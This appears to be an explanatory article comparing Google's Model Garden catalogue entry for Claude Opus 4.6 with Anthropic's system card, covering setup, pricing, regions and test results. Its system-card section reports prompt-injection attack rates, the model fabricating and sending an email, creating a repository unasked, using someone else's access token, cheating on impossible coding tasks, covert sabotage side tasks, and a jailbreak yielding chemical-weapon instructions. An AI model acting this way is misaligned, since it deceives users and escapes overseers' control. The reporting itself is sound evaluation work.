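# The Vertex AI Model Card for Claude Opus 4.6

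## What a model card is, and what Google's catalogue calls one

"Model card" can mean two kinds of document. In machine-learning research, it is a short disclosure in which a model's developer explains what the model is for, how they tested it and where it tends to fail. At Google Cloud, which rents computing and AI services to businesses, it is a page in an online catalogue called Model Garden, where customers can read about a model and switch it on. Claude Opus 4.6, a large language model that Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, has a catalogue page because Google sells access to Anthropic's models alongside its own. Google's model cards don't necessarily include the test results and known weaknesses that readers familiar with the research term may expect.

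### The original proposal

The research term also comes largely from Google. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced it, and eight of the nine authors gave Google addresses. They presented the paper in January 2019 at FAT*, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They complained that people who used a trained model had almost no way to learn its weaknesses beforehand. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and her collaborators later showed that such systems, by then already in use, made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Makers of electronic components, by contrast, had long supplied datasheets describing how a part performs under different test conditions.

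Mitchell and colleagues proposed a similar record for models, one or two pages long and published with the model. It would give test results for separate groups of people as well as for everyone together, because an average can hide a failure that affects one group. In their worked example, a classifier that detects smiles in photographs had a much higher false discovery rate for older men than for other groups, meaning that an unusually large share of the older men it labelled as smiling were not smiling. They suggested nine headings, which developers could adapt to their model.

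| Heading | What the developer discloses |
|---|---|
| Model Details | Who built the model and when, the version and how it differs from earlier ones, the type of model, the licence, where to send questions |
| Intended Use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and the uses that are out of scope |
| Factors | The groups of people, instruments (a type of camera, say) and environments across which performance may vary, and which of these the developer tested |
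| Metrics | The measures of performance and the reasons for choosing them, any decision thresholds, the method for estimating uncertainty |
| Evaluation Data | The test datasets, the reasons for choosing them, and any processing before the test |
| Training Data | The same detail where possible; failing that, at least how the relevant groups are distributed in the data |
| Quantitative Analyses | Results for each factor alone and for factors in combination, with confidence intervals where possible |
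| Ethical Considerations | Sensitive data, any bearing on health or safety, likely harms and who would suffer them, steps taken to reduce the risks |
| Caveats and Recommendations | Remaining concerns, such as further tests that the results call for or groups missing from the test data |

The proposal lets companies leave proprietary training techniques out of Model Details, and a developer whose training data is confidential may give only basic facts about it. Mitchell and colleagues were stricter about testing. They wanted the evaluation data to include datasets that outsiders can obtain, so that a third party could check the numbers. They also wanted a new card with every release. Their second example, a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity, shows why. Its first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while its fifth gave more equitable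 results, so a card for one version would have misled users of the other.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledges a weak point in the scheme, which is that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of the developer who writes it. The paper considers it unlikely that cards could soon be standardised tightly enough to prevent misleading ones, and recommends outside audits and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) as complements.

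The original model card template also fits Opus 4.6 poorly. A handful of error rates describe a smile detector fairly well because it does one thing, but Opus 4.6 writes text and code on almost any subject and can operate a computer. *EvalCards* (2025), a later proposal for reporting how developers evaluate general-purpose models, points out that the older template's guidance predates such models and that the template, although it has a heading for ethical considerations, has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments.

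Anthropic publishes its own document, the system card, which is a long report on the model's capabilities, the safety tests Anthropic ran and the decision to release the model. The catalogue card is a separate document from Google and is not Anthropic's account of those tests. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of deployment safeguards meant to stop users from getting dangerous help from the model and security safeguards meant to stop anyone from stealing it.

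### Model Garden and partner models

Google Cloud describes Model Garden as a library for discovering, testing, customising and deploying models from Google and its partners. It held more than 200 models in April 2026 (Gerstenhaber and Bachman, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, powering the next wave of agents*). Customers can filter the catalogue by task, provider, feature or who manages the model (Google, a partner or the customer), and click through to a model's card.

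The card also contains controls for using the model. Google Cloud's *Use models in Model Garden* directs customers to a model's catalogue entry to try out a prompt, tune the model (train it further on their own examples) or deploy it. The available buttons depend on the model. With an open model such as Google's Gemma 3, the customer can click "Deploy", choose a machine type and run a copy on rented hardware.

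Claude works differently because it is a partner model, a model from another company that Google serves as a managed service. Customers don't handle a copy of the model or maintain any machines. They send requests to Google's endpoints, the web addresses where its service receives them. Google Cloud customers can also buy Claude in a form that Anthropic manages, and Google Cloud presents the two options side by side as "Google managed" and "Anthropic managed". The Model Garden card belongs to the Google-managed option.

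When Opus 4.6 launched, Model Garden was part of Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for building with AI. About eleven weeks later, on 22 April 2026, Google made Vertex AI part of a new product called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, or Agent Platform for short. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list the name changes, including "Vertex AI Model Garden" to "Model Garden" and "Vertex AI API" to "Agent Platform API". "Vertex AI model card" is therefore an older name for a Model Garden model card.

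The dates on Google's pages don't reliably show when the name changed. *Claude Mythos Preview* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) is dated 7 April, two weeks before the launch, but it uses the new name and includes an editor's note explaining that Vertex AI "has evolved". Google presumably revised the post afterwards. The old name also remains in code. Google's sample programs for Claude still import a component called `AnthropicVertex`, and the version label in each request begins with "vertex".

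### From the card to a first request

The catalogue card matters in practice because a customer enables Claude from it. Google Cloud tells customers who want a Claude model to go to that model's card, and Google Cloud's *Request predictions with Claude models* sets out the surrounding steps. Together with Google's rules on permissions for partner models, they come to this:

1. An administrator grants the necessary rights. Whoever will enable the model needs a role called Consumer Procurement Entitlement Manager. Whoever will send requests needs the permission `aiplatform.endpoints.predict`, which comes with the role Agent Platform User.
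2. If the organisation restricts which Google services its staff may use, an administrator must allow the Cloud Commerce Consumer Procurement API, which Google requires for enabling partner models. Any policy that limits the choice of models in Model Garden must also admit partner models.
3. The customer selects or creates a Google Cloud project, checks that billing is active, and turns on the Agent Platform API.
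4. The customer finds the model in Model Garden, opens its card and clicks "Enable". The customer has to accept terms of service as well.
5. A developer sends a request, either with Anthropic's programming kit or as a plain web request. The address identifies the project, the location, the publisher (`anthropic`) and the model (`claude-opus-4-6`). The body contains the messages and a ceiling on the length of the reply.

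Some customers can't complete the fourth step because their billing account is managed by a reseller that Anthropic bars from reselling its products. These customers can neither accept the terms nor enable Claude. In an undated thread on Google's developer forum, *Can't Enable any Anthropic Models*, one reply describes a request form and says that Anthropic must approve access. Google's current steps don't mention a separate approval, so the reply may describe an older procedure.

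Enabling a model and using it require separate permissions. Someone with purchasing rights can open the card and click "Enable" for a project. A colleague who only has permission to use the model can then send requests to Opus 4.6 by its model name without opening the card. People who build with the model could therefore easily miss a warning that appears only on the card.

### What the card contains

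Google displays the catalogue card for Opus 4.6 inside its Cloud console. Searches found no public copy of the text, so it is unclear whether the card includes test results, a description of the training data or a link to Anthropic's system card. Google's public description of the model is on a separate documentation page, which links to the card.

The best available account of what such cards look like is a post on Google's developer forum, *Vertex AI PublisherModel API does not expose Model Garden model card metadata*. In it, the user Surendra_Galwa reports that the cards for models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI show a display name, an overview or description, and tags such as "Text", "Chat" and "Multimodal". The list may be incomplete, since the post introduces it with "including", and it does not describe the Opus 4.6 card in particular.

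In the post, Surendra_Galwa complained about Google's PublisherModel API, which lets programs look up models in the catalogue. The user wanted to compile an inventory of models automatically, but the API returned none of the three items, only technical details such as the model's resource name, open-source category and launch stage. The user asked whether Google left the card's text out on purpose and whether there was another way to get it. Someone replied that they would check with the Model Garden team, but the thread contained nothing further as of June 2026.

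Google Cloud's API reference, *REST Resource*, partly supports the complaint. The main record for a model has no field for a display name, an overview or tags. Optional fields nested deeper can hold a default display name for use in deployment and pieces of documentation, for which Google gives "OVERVIEW" and "USE CASES" as example titles. In Google's sample response for Gemma 3, the display name is just the identifier `gemma-3-1b-it`. The API can therefore carry part of a card's content for some models, but the reference does not show whether Google fills in these fields for Claude. It also lists no dedicated field for test results or training data.

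This matters more because Google treats the card as a source of information about the model, not just as a shop page. On its page about partner models, Google Cloud says that the certifications of its generative AI services still apply when a customer uses a partner model as a managed service. For questions about the models themselves, it says that "additional information can be found in the respective Model Card" or that customers can contact the publisher.

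That division of labour makes sense only if the card is detailed enough. The certifications cover Google's service. A hospital may want to know how often Opus 4.6 makes mistakes with medical records, and a bank may want to know what Anthropic tested before release. These are questions about the model, and Google's guidance sends both customers to the card first. The questions fall under Factors, Quantitative Analyses and Caveats in the 2019 template, and a name, a short overview and a few tags could not answer them. If the Opus 4.6 card holds little more than Surendra_Galwa lists, customers are left with the second option, going to Anthropic.

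### What Google's security scan covers

Google checks partner models before it offers them. Under the heading of model security scanning, it says that models from featured partners undergo "model checkpoint scans to ensure authenticity". A checkpoint is the saved file or files that hold a model's trained parameters. Google doesn't describe the method, but the scans presumably confirm that nobody has swapped or altered the files the publisher supplied.

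Models from Hugging Face, a large public repository of AI models, go through a different process. Hugging Face and an outside scanner search their files for malware, stray secrets such as passwords, and file formats and components that can conceal executable code. Model Garden blocks models that Hugging Face flags as unsafe, and marks suspicious ones but still lets customers deploy them.

All of these checks examine files, not the model's replies to questions, so an authentic model could pass them and still invent legal citations or help a user commit a crime. The phrase "thorough testing and benchmarking" in the same passage refers to Google's containers, the software packages in which it runs and tunes models, not to the models themselves.

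Customers who want evidence about the model's behaviour can gather some themselves with Google's Gen AI evaluation service, which supports Anthropic's models. They first have to enable the model by clicking the button on the card.

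## What Google publishes about Claude Opus 4.6

Most of what Google tells the public about Opus 4.6 is on the model's documentation page. The page opens with a short promotional description, then lists the model's name and limits, where it runs, and the earliest date Google may withdraw it. On 29 November 2026, the page had no test results, description of the training data, or list of known weaknesses.

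### The documentation page, field by field

| Field | Google's entry | What it means for a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Model ID | `claude-opus-4-6` | The name a developer puts in the request address |
| Launch stage | GA (generally available) | Google offers the model for production use, not as a preview |
| Inputs | Text, code, images, documents | The model accepts no audio or video |
| Outputs | Text | Replies can contain code, but not pictures or finished files |
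| Maximum input | 1,000,000 tokens | Very roughly 750,000 English words, since a token is a word or part of one |
| Maximum output | 128,000 tokens | The ceiling for a single reply |
| Image and document limits | Links to Anthropic's documentation | Google gives no limits of its own here |
| Versions | One, released 5 February 2026 | There is no older or newer variant to choose |
| Model availability | `us-east5`, `europe-west1`, `asia-southeast1`, global endpoint | The places to which a customer can address requests |
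| ML processing | US multi-region, Europe multi-region, `asia-southeast1` | The areas in which Google runs the model |
| Quota limits | Separate entries for the three regions and the global endpoint | Google caps usage in each location separately |
| Pricing | A link | The page itself has no prices |
| Retirement date | Not sooner than 5 February 2027 | Google guarantees a minimum period and sets no end date |

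The release date is slightly uncertain. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes* announce Opus 4.6 in Model Garden on 4 February, a day before the date on the documentation page, and Google doesn't explain the difference.

Above these fields, Google recommends the model for seven kinds of work:

- long-running agents, meaning programs in which the model carries out a task over many steps, such as customer support
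- coding, from everyday tasks to projects that take hours or days
- cybersecurity, with agents that patch vulnerabilities before anyone exploits them
- financial analysis, including prediction and risk management
- computer use, in which the model operates a computer as a person would
- business tasks such as creating and editing slides, documents and spreadsheets
- research that combines several sources of data

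Google gives no measurements to support these recommendations. For instance, it calls the model "highly accurate" at computer use without giving an error rate. Anthropic's system card contains test results.

### How Google's description changed

Gerstenhaber (2026), in *Announcing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Vertex AI*, called Opus 4.6 "Anthropic's most powerful model yet". By 4 September, Google Cloud's list of partner models described Opus 5 as "Anthropic's most advanced Opus model" and Opus 4.6 as "a high-intelligence model" and an industry leader in coding, agents, computer use and enterprise workflows. Google used exactly the same description for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, so customers could not use it to choose between the three.

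Opus 5 also soon lost its title to Opus 5.5, which Google added to Model Garden on 22 September. A week later, on a separate list of Claude models, Google Cloud called Opus 5.5 the most advanced Opus model and Opus 5 "high-intelligence". On the same list, it described Opus 4.6 as "optimized for" coding, enterprise agents, real-time operational workflows and professional work. The November documentation page has the same description without the operational workflows. By 17 November, Google Cloud had stopped featuring Opus 4.6 on its marketing page for Claude.

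These changes follow the release of newer models and are not evidence that Opus 4.6 itself got better or worse. They also come from several pages, so they aren't successive edits of one text. For example, the launch post lists five recommended uses, without cybersecurity or research. Google may have added those two later, or its documentation page may have included them from the start.

Readers can't settle such questions from Google's pages, because the documentation page has no list of changes. Google Cloud's release notes for Agent Platform list launches, fixes and withdrawals, but as of 23 November they included no edit to the Opus 4.6 page. Google does sometimes announce documentation changes, as it did on 2 June for its pages on abuse monitoring and data retention. It also added an editor's note to the launch post explaining that the post had been updated to include Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper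 model released later in February, but it didn't identify the new sentences. A dated copy of the pages would help customers who later need to prove what Google told them about the model.

### When the long context left preview

Gerstenhaber's launch post included a table of features, most of them generally available, including the 128,000-token output and web search. Two were still in preview: the Compaction API, which condenses a long conversation so that it can continue, and the 1M-token context window, which is the amount of text the model can take into account at once.

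The long context window probably left preview on Google Cloud on or around 13 March 2026, but Google's own pages, including its release notes, don't confirm the date. Willison (2026), in *13th March 2026*, linked to Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, which refers to Anthropic's own platform. A summary of that announcement on the news aggregator daily.dev lists Vertex AI among the places where the long window was available.

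The preview had ended by late November at the latest, when the documentation page listed the million-token limit without qualification. On 17 November, Google Cloud's marketing page still advertised "a 1M token context window (preview)". That sentence is probably left over from the February launch post, which has an almost identical one that includes the model names.

### Differences from Anthropic's own API

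A developer who already uses Claude through Anthropic has to change little in the request itself. According to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*, the model's name moves from the body of the request to the URL, and the version label moves from a header to the body, where its value must be `vertex-2023-10-16`. Anthropic's SDKs for seven languages handle both, so the changes mainly affect developers who write their own HTTP requests.

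The missing features are a bigger obstacle. As of 2 September 2026, Anthropic listed these as unsupported on Google Cloud:

- web addresses as sources for images and documents, and the Files API for uploading them separately
- three tools that run on Anthropic's servers, namely code execution, web fetch and advisor
- Agent Skills, programmatic tool calling and the connector for MCP, a standard way of linking models to outside tools and data
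- the API endpoints for batches of messages, lists of models, administration, compliance, and usage and cost
- Claude Managed Agents
- server-side fallback, which developers have to replace with code of their own

Many features still work, including prompt caching, citations, web search, and the tools for computer use and memory. Customers can't use Anthropic's Message Batches endpoint, but Google sells its own batch processing for Claude requests.

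The gaps affect some of the uses Google recommends. Google promotes Opus 4.6 for generating and editing office files, but the model returns only text. Developers on Google Cloud can't use Anthropic's code execution tool to turn that text into a slide deck, so they have to supply other software. A researcher's agent can search the web with Anthropic's tool but needs a different one to fetch a particular page.

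Google also limits each request to 30 MB, which can restrict work with long documents. Because web addresses and the Files API are unavailable, images must be included in the request itself. A million tokens of plain text take up only a few megabytes, so text alone is unlikely to reach the limit, but images easily can. In its March announcement, Anthropic raised the maximum to 600 images or PDF pages per request. If that maximum also applies on Google Cloud, 600 images would have to average 50 kilobytes or less to fit, which is small for a scanned page.

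Anthropic's lists cover Claude on Google Cloud in general, and Opus 4.6 may lack features that newer models have. For example, Google made fast mode, which speeds up the model's output, generally available on 9 November, starting with Claude Fable 5.2.

### Endpoints and processing regions

Customers can send requests for Opus 4.6 to a global endpoint or to one of three regional ones. With the global endpoint, Google may process the request in any region that supports the model, which improves availability but can make replies slower. With a regional endpoint, Google processes the request in the region the customer chose. Organisations that care where their requests are processed can block the global endpoint with a Google Cloud policy setting.

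The choice also affects provisioned throughput, in which a customer pays a fixed fee to reserve capacity. Google's documentation lists all four locations under the heading "Includes fixed quota & Provisioned Throughput", which suggests that it is available at each of them. Anthropic, however, states that it requires a regional endpoint.

Google's third type of endpoint, the multi-region endpoint, distributes requests among several regions within the United States or the European Union. Google Cloud limits it to Claude versions 4.7 and later, so it isn't available for Opus 4.6. The documentation page lists "Multi-region" twice under "ML processing", but that field describes where Google does the computing, not where the customer sends requests.

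The two fields can cover different areas. A European customer sends requests to `europe-west1`, a single region, but the processing entry for Europe is the whole multi-region. This probably means that Google may run the model elsewhere in Europe. Google also warns on its partner page that it stores data in the selected region but that the processing location may vary. A regional endpoint may therefore not be enough for a company that has to keep processing within one European country. In Asia the two areas are the same, since both fields list `asia-southeast1` (Singapore).

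### What a request costs

The documentation page leaves prices to a link, but Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) has list prices for Opus 4.6 on Google's platform, effective from 31 August. Regional endpoints cost 10% more than the global one. For a request with 100,000 input tokens and a reply of 5,000 tokens, the calculation is:

| | Global endpoint | Regional endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million input tokens | $5.00 | $5.50 |
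| Price per million output tokens | $25.00 | $27.50 |
| 100,000 input tokens | $0.50 | $0.55 |
| 5,000 output tokens | $0.125 | $0.1375 |
| **Total** | **$0.625** | **$0.6875** |

Batch processing halves these totals for customers who can wait for results. Prompt caching lowers costs for customers who send the same material repeatedly. Suppose an analyst asks several questions about a 100,000-token contract through the global endpoint and gets a 5,000-token answer each time. Storing the contract in the cache for five minutes costs $6.25 per million tokens, which raises the cost of the first request to $0.75. Rereading it costs $0.50 per million, so each later request costs about $0.175 if the analyst sends it before the cache expires, and caching reduces the total from the second question onward.

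The price per token doesn't depend on input length, so 900,000 input tokens cost $4.50 on the global endpoint. That was unusual in March, when Willison pointed out that OpenAI charged more for GPT-5.4 prompts above 272,000 tokens and Google charged more for Gemini 3.1 Pro prompts above 200,000.

It is less clear whether Google charges for failed requests to Claude. On its main pricing page, Google Cloud promises to charge only for successful requests, but the page covers Google's own models and refers readers elsewhere for partner models such as Claude.

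Google charges the same $5 and $25 prices for Opus 4.6 as Anthropic does on its own API. Anthropic lists the model's immediate successors, Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, at the same rates.

### Retirement

Google lists the model's retirement date as "not sooner than February 5, 2027", which is one year after its release. Anthropic explains that companies that run Claude on their own platforms set their own retirement schedules, so Google's date applies to Vertex AI customers rather than Anthropic's.

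Google announced the planned shutdowns of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3 Haiku six months ahead, according to its Vertex AI release notes. As of 23 November 2026, the newer Agent Platform notes had no such announcement for Opus 4.6, so another six-month notice would put its shutdown in late May 2027 at the earliest. However, Google has not promised that much notice, and it gave users of another partner model, xAI's Grok 4.1, only about six weeks.

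Customers who depend on a single region may need the time. Anthropic notes in its sample code that regional endpoints support Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, while newer models use global or multi-region endpoints. The multi-region endpoints cover only the United States and the European Union. Based on this, a customer who now keeps Opus 4.6 requests in Singapore could not do the same with a newer Opus model.

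## What Anthropic's system card adds to Google's description

Google recommends Opus 4.6 for seven kinds of work without giving measurements. Anthropic's 213-page *System Card* (2026) has test results for several of them, including computer use, coding, cybersecurity and financial analysis. Anthropic, which makes the model, ran most of the tests itself and names the outside testers who ran the rest. The results are still much more specific than Google's wording, and some are unflattering.

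Anthropic also ran most capability tests at maximum effort, a favourable setting that lets the model spend more tokens on a task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks that the model carries out by typing commands, it scored 65.4% at maximum effort and 55.1% at low effort. Customers who lower the setting to save money are likely to get weaker results.

### Computer use

Google calls the model "highly accurate" at computer use. Anthropic measured this with OSWorld-Verified, which tests whether a model can complete ordinary tasks, such as editing documents and managing files, on a live computer with a mouse and keyboard. Averaged over five runs, Opus 4.6 succeeded at the first attempt 72.7% of the time, up from 66.3% for Opus 4.5, but still failed more than one task in four.

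Computer use also exposes the model to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Anthropic tested this with Shade, a tool from its research partner Gray Swan that keeps refining its attacks. The results below are for extended thinking, in which the model reasons longer before it acts. The safeguards are mainly classifiers that detect injected instructions and alert the model.

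| Model and protection | Attacks that succeeded at one attempt | Goals the attacker achieved within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, with safeguards | 9.7% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.5, no added safeguards | 28.0% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.5, with safeguards | 17.3% | 64.3% |

A persistent attacker therefore achieved more than half of the goals even with the safeguards on. The 200-attempt percentages are all multiples of one fourteenth, so there were probably only 14 goals, and the difference between 57.1% and 64.3% may be a single goal. Anthropic expects lower rates in real use because the test paired a strong attacker with simplified scenarios in which the model could always find the injected text. It also says the safeguards are on by default in many of its own products, but that doesn't show whether developers who use the model through Google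 get them.

The model can also act without the user's approval when there is no attacker. Anthropic altered some computer-use tasks so the model could not complete them as intended, then checked whether it worked around the obstacle without asking. In one task, the model had to forward an email that wasn't in the inbox. It sometimes wrote the email itself, with made-up contents, and sent it. In another, it had to tag an issue in a code repository that didn't exist, so it created the repository and the issue.

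Opus 4.6 did this more often than earlier Claude models, and it continued even when its instructions discouraged it. However, it was slightly less likely than Opus 4.5 to exploit the blatant shortcuts Anthropic had planted, such as credentials for getting past a login page. For a business that wants the model to handle email, the most important finding is probably that instructions didn't stop the behaviour, since a stricter prompt is the obvious remedy. Having a person approve each message before the software sends it would be safer.

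Deliberate misuse is also harder to prevent in this setting. The model refused about 88% of attempts at 112 harmful computer tasks, almost exactly the same rate as Opus 4.5. In a separate small pilot, an automated tester got Opus 4.6 to write, in a spreadsheet, detailed instructions for making mustard gas. Anthropic concluded that its standard alignment training is probably less effective when the model works through a graphical interface.

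### Coding

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems that human engineers have confirmed are solvable. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 80.8% of them over 25 trials, about the same as Opus 4.5's 80.9%.

Google also recommends the model for software projects that take hours or days. Anthropic looked separately at 45 SWE-bench problems that would each take an engineer more than an hour, and the model solved 21 of them on average. Each problem is a single bug report, which is a much smaller job than a project lasting days.

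A coding model can also cheat by reward hacking, which means satisfying the letter of a task but not its purpose, for example by writing code that returns the right answers only for the test cases. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 never did this on a set of coding problems where earlier models often had. On tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, it cheated 50% of the time instead of giving up. The rate fell to 23% when the prompt told it not to hard-code answers and to report unreasonable tasks. With the same prompt, Opus 4.5 cheated 35% of the time and the cheaper Sonnet 4.5 did so 20% of the time.

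Prompting therefore helps with coding, but it didn't stop the unapproved workarounds in computer use. Developers would benefit from including such an instruction, and from checking the code itself when the model reports that it has finished a doubtful task.

Anthropic also tested the model in more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios, with Opus 4.5 as the grader. Opus 4.6 was more careful than Opus 4.5 about reading files and avoiding destructive commands, though it sometimes spent too long exploring before a simple fix. Anthropic's staff saw worse behaviour while trying out the model. When one of them asked it to submit a code change on GitHub without being logged in, it searched for a way in and used an access token it had recognised as someone else's. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code, its coding tool, to reduce such behaviour, but developers who build other tools on Google's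 endpoint have to write their own instructions.

### Cybersecurity

Google promotes agents that patch vulnerabilities, whereas Anthropic's cyber tests mostly measure whether the model can find and exploit them. Many are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the contestant has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system or program. With 30 attempts at each challenge, the model solved:

- 13 of 13 on web applications
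- 16 of 18 on cryptography
- 5 of 7 on attacking software on a remote server
- 6 of 6 on reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does
- 5 of 5 on networks of several machines

The totals don't quite match Anthropic's descriptions of the test sets. For instance, the system card describes 15 web challenges but reports results for 13, and it describes four network challenges but reports results for five.

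These totals include challenges from Cybench, a public set of 40, of which Anthropic ran 37. Opus 4.6 solved them in 93% of single attempts, compared with 79% for Opus 4.5, and solved every one within 30 attempts. Anthropic now considers the benchmark too easy to measure further progress. In CyberGym, a model has to reproduce known flaws in open-source software from a brief description. Opus 4.6 succeeded on the first attempt at 66.6% of the 1,507 tasks, up from 51.0% for Opus 4.5.

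The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested the model for a week and found previously unknown vulnerabilities in both open and closed-source software. This is good evidence that Opus 4.6 can find flaws, but none of these tests required it to write a patch, so they support only part of Google's recommendation. Anthropic also warns that it may block traffic it judges malicious, which could hamper some legitimate security work. That matters to the defenders Google is addressing.

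### Financial analysis

Finance Agent is a public benchmark that tests how well models can research questions about the reports that public companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Vals AI, which publishes the benchmark, ran the test and found that Opus 4.6 was correct 60.7% of the time. This was the best result then available, ahead of 56.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 55.2% for Opus 4.5.

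Anthropic added a test of its own, Real-World Finance, with about 50 tasks from investment banking, private equity, hedge funds and corporate finance. Around 80% of them call for a spreadsheet, and the rest for slides or text documents. Opus 4.6 scored higher than any earlier Claude model. Most of Anthropic's stated caveats concern this test:

- No independent party has validated it.
- It leaves out accounting, treasury work and regulatory compliance.
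- It grades a single pass, while most analysts refine a document over several rounds.

Anthropic also warns that the model's output may need human review, particularly in high-stakes work. Google recommends the model for prediction and risk management, but Anthropic's finance tests cover research, analysis and document creation, not forecast accuracy.

### The release decision

Anthropic uses its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, to decide which safeguards a model needs. For Opus 4.6, specialist teams tested the model and wrote a report, and another internal team criticised it. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer and its CEO then chose ASL-3 because of the model's demonstrated capabilities, and judged that it had not crossed the next thresholds, which concern weapons and AI research. The policy has no formal threshold for cyber capabilities,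 so the cyber results could not trigger a higher level.

Anthropic based its weapons assessment partly on a trial in which experts worked with the model's help. The model still made errors serious enough to produce unworkable protocols, but Anthropic called the conclusion less clear than it would like.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a model that could do the whole job of one of its junior remote researchers. The company had planned to use benchmarks to rule this out, but Opus 4.6 roughly reached the limits Anthropic had set for them. On one suite of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out the threshold, and the model scored 0.61. On another task, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster with the help of experimental supporting software. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speedup takes a human expert about 40 hours.

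Anthropic therefore relied mainly on staff judgement. It asked 16 technical employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, given up to three months of improvements to the tools around it. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model could do so already. Anthropic then contacted the five who disagreed with the majority, some of whom had given other answers that seemed inconsistent. All five either had an easier or different standard in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection, so Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher, even with those improvements.

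The follow-up may well have corrected real misunderstandings. But Anthropic describes no similar check on the eleven who had given the convenient answer, and employees may find it awkward to stand by a view when their employer questions it. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objected more broadly that if a model passes every test for an ability, the tester should either presume it has the ability or accept that better tests were needed. thezvi still thought ASL-3 was the correct level for this model, but doubted that the process would reliably reach the right answer for Opus 5.

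Anthropic concedes much of this. It says the case that Opus 4.6 hasn't crossed the research threshold is weaker than for any earlier model, and it expects models to cross it in the near future. It also discloses that staff under time pressure used Opus 4.6 to debug the systems that were testing it, although it doesn't believe this created a significant risk.

In a sabotage test, Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed when prompted to. Anthropic's separate Sabotage Risk Report, published on 10 February, assesses such risks and the safeguards against them.

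### The nine headings as a checklist

The nine headings of the 2019 model card proposal offer a rough way to compare the two documents.

| Heading | Google's documentation page | Anthropic's system card |
|---|---|---|
| Model Details | Yes: name, version, date, limits | Yes: training methods and reasoning modes, in outline |
| Intended Use | Partly: seven uses, but none marked out of scope | Partly: refers to the Usage Policy for prohibited uses |
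| Factors | No | Partly: language, effort setting, type of interface |
| Metrics | No | Yes |
| Evaluation Data | No | Partly: some test sets are private |
| Training Data | No | Partly: types of source only |
| Quantitative Analyses | No | Yes: some with error margins |
| Ethical Considerations | No | Yes: misuse, bias, user wellbeing |
| Caveats and Recommendations | No | Yes: for individual tests |

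Every heading has an entry in at least one column, but Training Data has little in either. Anthropic lists public web pages up to May 2025, data from other companies and contractors, conversations from users who opted in, and material it generated itself. It doesn't give proportions, and neither company gives the distribution of relevant groups in the data, which is the minimum Mitchell and colleagues asked for.

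The system card does better at showing how results vary between groups of users, at least by language. In one test, Opus 4.6 wrongly refused 1.09% of harmless requests in Arabic and 0.37% in English. Both rates are low, but a company's Arabic-speaking customers would get wrongful refusals about three times as often as its English-speaking customers.

### Corrections after publication

Anthropic has revised the system card since launch and keeps a dated list of the changes at the front.

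| Date (2026) | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 6 February | Specified "OSWorld-Verified" wherever the card had "OSWorld"; replaced "model card" with "system card" on one page |
| 10 February | Added links to the Sabotage Risk Report; corrected a score on an image test by 0.1 points; reworded a commitment on future sabotage reports |
| 17 February | Lowered the score on Humanity's Last Exam with tools from 53.1% to 53.0% |
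| 6 March | Lowered the single-agent score on BrowseComp from 83.97% to 83.73%, and the multi-agent score from 86.81% to 86.57% |

Searches found no later revision. The 6 February name change was incomplete, because the 10 February entry again refers to the "Opus 4.5 model card". Anthropic evidently used "system card" and "model card" interchangeably, so its report is easier to confuse with Google's catalogue card.

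The score changes in the last two rows came from better detection of cheating. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very difficult academic questions, and BrowseComp has 1,266 that require searching the web. A model with web access can sometimes find a page that discusses the test and gives away the answer. With improved checks, Anthropic found three more such cases on Humanity's Last Exam, three in the single-agent BrowseComp results and 11 in the multi-agent ones. Anthropic reran the 11 multi-agent questions with the leaks removed, and the model still got eight right. It marked the three single-agent answers wrong without rerunning the questions, which accounts for the 0.24-point drop in that score (three out of 1,266).

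These corrections wouldn't change anyone's decision to buy. The BrowseComp score has a bigger limitation for Google's customers, because Anthropic obtained it using web fetch and programmatic tool calling, which Anthropic listed in September as unsupported on Google Cloud.

Other corrections have been more substantial. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 originally stated that the only material from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test, in the model's training data was the public training set. The corrected version says that the training data also drew on the public test set, although the reported scores came from other questions. The changelog makes the error easy to find.

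### Whether a short catalogue entry is enough

A short entry covers much of what buyers need. Someone setting up a service needs the model's name, its input limit and the regions where it runs, and would not want to search 213 pages for them. Google isn't withholding Anthropic's full report by leaving it out, since the report is public. Copying the results could even do harm if Google missed corrections such as those in February and March.

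But a short page can still include test results. The 2019 proposal called for them in a document of one or two pages, and *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a later standard for releasing AI models, recommends that a model card cover evaluation, risks and mitigations. Google also goes beyond specifications on its documentation page, recommending uses and praising the model's accuracy. Buyers who read that praise need to know about the failures too, but the text of the page doesn't mention the system card.

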